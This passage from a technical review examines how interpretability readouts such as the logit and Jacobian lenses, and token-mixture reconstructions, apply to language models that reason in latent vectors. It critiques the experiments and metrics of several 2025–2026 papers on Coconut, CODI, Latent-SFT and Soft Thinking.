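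In Anthropic's comparisons with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens was better at revealing known middle steps, especially in earlier layers, and deleting its vectors changed the output about twice as much on two-step questions. This is a reason to prefer its vectors when building a dictionary for a middle layer. The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports two objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and he objects that the team chose the boundaries of the middle band after seeing the results. Anthropic's paper concedes both points.

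*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for much of the Jacobians' total size. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs, which may improve the lens. If this filter changes the lens vectors, the set of k tokens that best approximates a state will also change.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to open models that run the same layers several times. In one, Ouro-2.6B, the name of a passage's language was easier to read when the task required it. In a version with further training on reasoning examples, the name was equally easy to read whether or not the task required it. So further training can change when a word appears in the readout.

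The same study shows how the choice of lens can distort a count of active tokens. The count was a reconstruction of the one in Anthropic's interactive demonstration, whose exact definition isn't documented. In Huginn, another looped model, the count rose steadily with depth when the researchers used four lenses for the whole model, which made it look as if each pass added content. But later stretches of the model were also closer to their lenses' target layers. When each lens covered a single pass, the count rose towards each target and then dropped again. So part of the steady rise came from layers getting closer to their lens's target.

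## Results for models that reason in vectors instead of text

When a language model reasons in text, its next input is always the embedding of one chosen token. Models that reason in latent tokens instead feed back a vector that can hold more information than a word but that people can't read directly.

### Coconut and CODI

Much of the research on latent tokens uses two designs, Coconut and CODI. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares them. In both designs, a marker token starts the latent reasoning, the model runs for a fixed number of steps (usually six), and a second marker switches it back to text for the answer.

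Coconut uses the last layer's hidden state, unchanged, as the next input. Its training starts with written reasoning steps and replaces them with latent tokens in stages, until no text is left between the question and the answer.

CODI trains one model to reason both in text and in latent tokens, and trains the hidden states of the two modes to match at a token near the answer. It also passes each final hidden state through a small trained network before feeding it back into the model. Token readouts usually describe this network's input, but the next position receives its output. Anyone running a replacement test on CODI therefore has to specify which of the two vectors they replace.

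Latent tokens are a natural place to try k-token reconstructions because the model receives them where it would normally receive token embeddings. Reasoning in text corresponds to k = 1 with a coefficient of 1, while projecting a latent token onto all V embeddings would return it unchanged. Measuring accuracy at values of k in between would show how many tokens are needed to preserve the information the model uses.

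In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe models with tied weights as choosing a token by projecting the hidden state onto the nearest embedding. This is accurate only if all embeddings have the same length, because the models choose by dot product.

Replacing a latent token also blocks only one path by which information reaches later positions. Those positions can still attend to the question and to the lower-layer states at the position that produced the token. A model may therefore answer correctly even if the replacement keeps none of the latent token's information.

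### Tasks that don't need latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with each design on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug contains school maths problems, while PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories, such as "Every kerpus is a yumpus". They ended the latent reasoning early and recorded how many latent tokens the model needed before its answer stopped changing.

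On the logic puzzles, the latent models needed an average of 0–4% of their latent tokens, while models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of their written steps. On the maths problems, the latent models needed 23–69% of their latent tokens.

In a second experiment, they replaced every latent token with the average latent token for its position. This is a reconstruction with k = 0, since it uses only the mean. The third column below shows the original accuracy minus the drop they measured.

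| Model | Maths accuracy, own latent tokens | Maths accuracy, average latent tokens | Change on logic puzzles, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 33.1% | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 42.2% | 10.7% | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.7% | 29.9% | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 56.0% | 31.0% | −0.1 to 0.0 |

A ten-token reconstruction could score perfectly on the logic puzzles without preserving anything, because the average vector also scores perfectly. Coconut on Llama is also a poor choice for a replacement test, since using the average vector lowers its maths score by only six points. CODI on GPT-2 Small is a better choice because a reconstruction that preserves nothing scores more than 30 points below one that preserves everything.

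Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same problem with ProsQA. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters using Coconut. Removing all the latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most one point. When they read the latent tokens with $W_U$, the final answer dominated the other entities in the puzzle from the first reasoning position onwards. In a model trained to reason in text, the intermediate entities came first and the answer dominated only at the end. They conclude that the Coconut models had learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it through the latent tokens.

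In 17 of 500 ProsQA test problems, the Coconut model answered correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them. These problems would be more useful for a replacement test than the others.

Even on maths, a large drop in a replacement test shows that a model uses its latent tokens, but not that reasoning in vectors makes it more accurate. A model that never learned to answer directly may fail without its latent tokens because it has no other method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. In these models, latent reasoning changed maths accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with answering directly. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues made the same comparison in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* and found an advantage of 4.9 points for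 CODI on GSM8k.

### Probability mass is not reconstruction

For three of their four maths models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the ten most likely tokens in the readout hold at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. The fourth, CODI on Llama, needs about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. These counts measure how concentrated the readout's probability is, not how many tokens are needed to replace a latent token.

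In the toy model with "cat" = (1, 0), "tax" = (0, 1) and "blue" = (1, 1), the state (3, 1) gives "blue" 71% of the probability, and the best multiple of the "blue" embedding captures 80% of the state's squared length. Tripling the state to (9, 3) raises the probability of "blue" to 95%, but the best multiple still captures 80% because the state's direction hasn't changed. With a coefficient of 1, the "blue" embedding would capture only 24% of the tripled state's squared length.

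The kept tokens can therefore have a high share of the probability and still reconstruct the hidden state poorly. The softmax probabilities also barely change when the hidden state moves in directions that $W_U$ covers weakly, although the next pass through the model may depend on those directions.

Counting the tokens that make up 90% of the probability can also overestimate how many are needed to rebuild a state. Ignoring normalisation, the zero vector gives every token the same probability, so the count is 90% of the vocabulary, even though no tokens are needed to rebuild that vector. Llama-3.2-1B has a width of 2,048, so any 2,048 linearly independent embeddings can rebuild each of its states exactly, and the figure of 5,000 can't be the number of tokens needed for a reconstruction.

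*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) plots Coconut's latent tokens and the vocabulary embeddings along three principal components. The two overlap before the model runs and lie far apart afterwards. This distance suggests that the first layers receive unusual inputs when the model feeds the latent tokens back, but the tokens could still lie within the span of the embeddings. Part of the distance could be a shift common to all latent tokens, which a reconstruction could restore by adding back their mean.

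### Reasoning steps among the top ten tokens

The top ten tokens can still show what a latent token contains. In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. With Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 10 and 3 first appear among the top tokens, and then 30 ranks first. Later 5 and 8 appear, then 40 ranks first, and finally 70, the correct total, ranks first.

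A search that works backwards from the final answer measures how often this happens. For each step of a known solution, the input numbers must appear among the top ten tokens at an earlier position than the result. Most problems have several valid solutions, and the search accepts any of them.

| Numbers the search may use | Coconut, GPT-2 Small | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the latent tokens | 65% | 8–17% |
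| Those in the latent tokens and the question | 93% | 65–71% |

The percentages cover problems that the models answered correctly. When the answer was wrong, the search found a valid solution in 24–36% of cases, even with the numbers from the question. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five randomly chosen problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in 2–8% of cases, so lists of ten tokens rarely contain a given solution by chance.

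This control is easier to beat than it looks, because the correct solution's starting numbers are already in the question and its final answer is in the model's output. For a two-step problem, the search then only has to find one intermediate result in the latent tokens. The solution to another problem usually has different starting numbers and a different final answer. A stricter control would keep the question's numbers and the final answer but change the intermediate results.

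Longer solutions are harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the success rate falls from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and for CODI it falls from 85% to 20%. Some of these failures come from the readout, which shows only single tokens and can miss decimals, percentages and long numbers. In others, the model seems to combine two steps into one.

In a further test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the numbers change with the question. They guessed the calculation behind each latent token from its top number, changed one of the inputs in the question and checked whether the top number changed to the new result. They tried three changes per step on 460 problems. When Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, they could confirm a complete chain of steps in 93% of cases if they required one change per step to work, and in 67% if they required all three. This is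 better evidence than finding the numbers once, but the model could still compute a number and then not use it.

### Replacing a latent token with one that holds the same number

Cywinski and colleagues tested whether a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B uses the intermediate results that appear in the readout. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one example, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then everyone recruits 2 more, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24. The readout showed the first intermediate result at the third latent token and the second at the fifth, often with high probability even when the model's final answer was wrong.

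They then replaced individual latent tokens with averages from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had a different intermediate result and the replacement was at the third or fifth position. Replacing the fifth latent token with the average for a different result made the model give the matching new answer much more often than replacing it with a random vector did. In most cases the model still didn't give the new answer, perhaps because the question pointed to the original one.

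To test whether the latent tokens were sufficient, the team obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal states over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent tokens raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Using averages from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well.

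The latent tokens therefore contributed mostly two small numbers in these problems, which makes a reconstruction from very few tokens plausible. But the replacement vectors were averages of real latent tokens, in the format the model was trained to use. The embedding of "8" may encode the same number in a form that CODI can't use. Replacing the third latent token with a multiple of that embedding would test this, with the averaged latent token as a baseline for how well a single number works in the right format.

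Simple templates also make this result more likely. In a study by Liang and Pan, as summarised by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, CODI encoded the intermediate results of short calculations but not the middle results of longer ones.

### Latent-SFT: training a model to use token mixtures

One can also train a model to use only token mixtures from the start, instead of replacing latent tokens in a finished model. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, a later version of Deng and colleagues' paper, does this with a method called Latent-SFT.

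Its definition of a latent token, any vector in the span of the embeddings, excludes nothing at full rank, so the restriction comes from the formula that the method actually uses:

$$z = E\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_U h}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The mixture includes the whole vocabulary rather than only k tokens.

The training has two phases:

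1. An encoder reads a written solution and compresses each short segment into one hidden state, which the formula turns into a mixture. A decoder has to reproduce the remaining steps and the answer from the question and the mixtures, without seeing the earlier written steps.
2. The language model learns to produce the same mixtures itself. Its training target at each latent position is the encoder's list of token probabilities, with random noise added so that the model doesn't memorise exact values.

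For comparison, the team trained a version that skips the formula and uses raw hidden states as latent tokens. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy with two written tokens per latent token.

| Model and test | Written reasoning | Raw hidden states | Token mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8k-Aug | 49.4% | 41.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of four maths tests | 53.8% | 47.7% | 55.8% |
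| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 73.8% | 67.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME24 | 17.7% | 7.8% | 19.2% |

Mixtures beat raw hidden states by 8 to 12 points in every row. Their advantage over written reasoning is less certain, because the team limited all the 7B models to about 4,000 reasoning tokens. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit before finishing. The mixtures averaged 1,484.

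The paper presents the comparison as support for its definition of a latent token. But with full-rank embeddings, the raw hidden states also satisfy that definition, so it can't explain why the mixtures did better. The advantage probably doesn't come from discarding information either. Llama-3.2-1B has tied weights, so in exact arithmetic the softmax mixture still determines the normalised hidden state. A more likely cause is that mixtures lie among the token embeddings, which are the inputs a pretrained model's first layers were trained on. The encoder's token probabilities may also be a better training target than a raw vector.

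The two models were trained separately, and each learned to use its own kind of latent token. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that mixtures could replace the raw hidden states of Coconut or CODI without hurting performance.

Using mixtures doesn't make the reasoning readable either. In the paper's example, the most likely tokens form a jumble of digits and arithmetic symbols, even though the model gets the right answer, 18.

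The team argues that the mixtures combine several lines of reasoning at once. For each problem, it collected alternative solutions and measured how much of the probability in each latent token's top 100 tokens fell on the matching part of each solution. It reports that this probability was typically spread over three or four solutions.

The formula behind this number is biased toward such a result because it averages the evidence over the steps instead of adding it up. Suppose one solution gets 60% of the probability at each of six steps and another gets 30%. The formula gives them weights of 67% and 33%, which counts as 1.9 parallel solutions, above the paper's threshold of 1.7. Multiplying the probabilities over the six steps would give the first solution 64 times the weight of the second and a count of about 1.1.

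Chang and colleagues came closer to replacing latent tokens in finished models. They moved the hidden states of Coconut and CODI part of the way towards the softmax mixture:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,E\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_U h}{\tau}\right)$$

With α = 1, this would be a complete replacement. The partial version raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points in all 24 comparisons, which covered four tests and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One point on GSM8K is only about 13 problems. Small changes unrelated to token mixtures, such as moving the states along a learned "energy" gradient, gave similar gains. In one of the study's tests, removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of the answers, so the models depended little on those tokens there. The results suggest that a small step towards the mixture is harmless, but a full replacement could still fail.

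### Soft Thinking and the number of tokens kept

Soft Thinking feeds mixtures of token embeddings back into ordinary language models without further training. The basic formula uses the whole vocabulary, but in practice researchers keep only the few most probable tokens.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report accuracy for different numbers of tokens with QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in text. The rows below use the same setting for stopping the reasoning early.

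| Next input | Tokens mixed | MATH500 | Average reasoning length on MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token | 1 | 97.1% | 4,326 | 77.3% |
| Weighted by probability | 10 | 96.8% | 4,056 | not tested |
| Weighted by probability | 15 | 96.8% | 4,003 | 76.3% |
| Equal weights | 3 | 94.0% | 5,388 | not tested |

QwQ-32B's accuracy hardly depends on whether each mixture contains one, ten or fifteen tokens. This is weak evidence of how many tokens it takes to represent a hidden state, because the model learned to reason with one token at a time, so its performance at k = 1 is its normal performance. The mixtures also aren't fitted to the hidden state, so adding tokens doesn't necessarily bring them closer to it.

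The extra tokens barely change the input. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as a split of about 95.5% on one token and 4.5% on another. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a mixture with its most likely token, the hidden states before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and the logit lens gave almost identical token probabilities in the middle layers.

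Equal weights make the mixture clearly different from a single token. With them, QwQ-32B scored about three points lower on MATH500 and its reasoning was 25% longer. Even then, the logit lens gave nearly the same probabilities in the middle layers for the mixture as for the top token alone. The researchers found this with mixtures of 3, 10 and 15 tokens and conclude that pretrained models collapse a mixture into one of its tokens. Anthropic's experiment with mixed country names showed a similar switch in Claude's middle layers.

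They also mixed random tokens in equal parts and measured the entropy of Pythia-1B's predictions at each layer. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights. This evidence is weaker because a model could use every token in the mixture and still be confident about the next token.

Many of the mixtures weren't very meaningful because the alternatives were often punctuation marks or formatting characters. An average of "(" and "{", for example, reflected uncertainty about notation, not about how to solve the problem.

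Training can make a restricted set of tokens more useful. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) introduces Soft Latent Thinking, which replaces the projection onto the full vocabulary with a small learned projection onto a reduced vocabulary, such as mathematical terms. This method did better than the others tested when each model had many attempts at a problem. Initializing the learned projection with the directions along which the embeddings vary most worked poorly in early trials, which suggests that those directions aren't necessarily the ones needed for reasoning. The method limits which tokens are available, but a latent token can still mix many of them.

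### Models trained from scratch

Coconut behaves differently when the model hasn't first learned to predict ordinary text. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. Two-layer models with a width of 768 averaged 96.0% accuracy over three runs, but 30.9% without latent tokens. The readout gave most of the probability to the correct next entity in the puzzle and a substantial share to other entities one step away.

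This agrees with a theory by Zhu and colleagues, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe. In the theory, the model explores all paths through the puzzle at once, and each latent token is the average of the embeddings of all entities reachable so far. Such a latent token would be an exact token mixture, with k equal to the number of reachable entities.

The small models are well suited to testing this because their vocabulary has only 40 tokens. The embeddings span at most 40 of the 768 dimensions, so projecting a vector onto all the embeddings can still lose information. A random vector would keep about 5% of its squared length. If the latent tokens kept nearly all of their squared length, and the model still solved the puzzles with the projected vectors, that would be evidence that it reasons in combinations of token embeddings.
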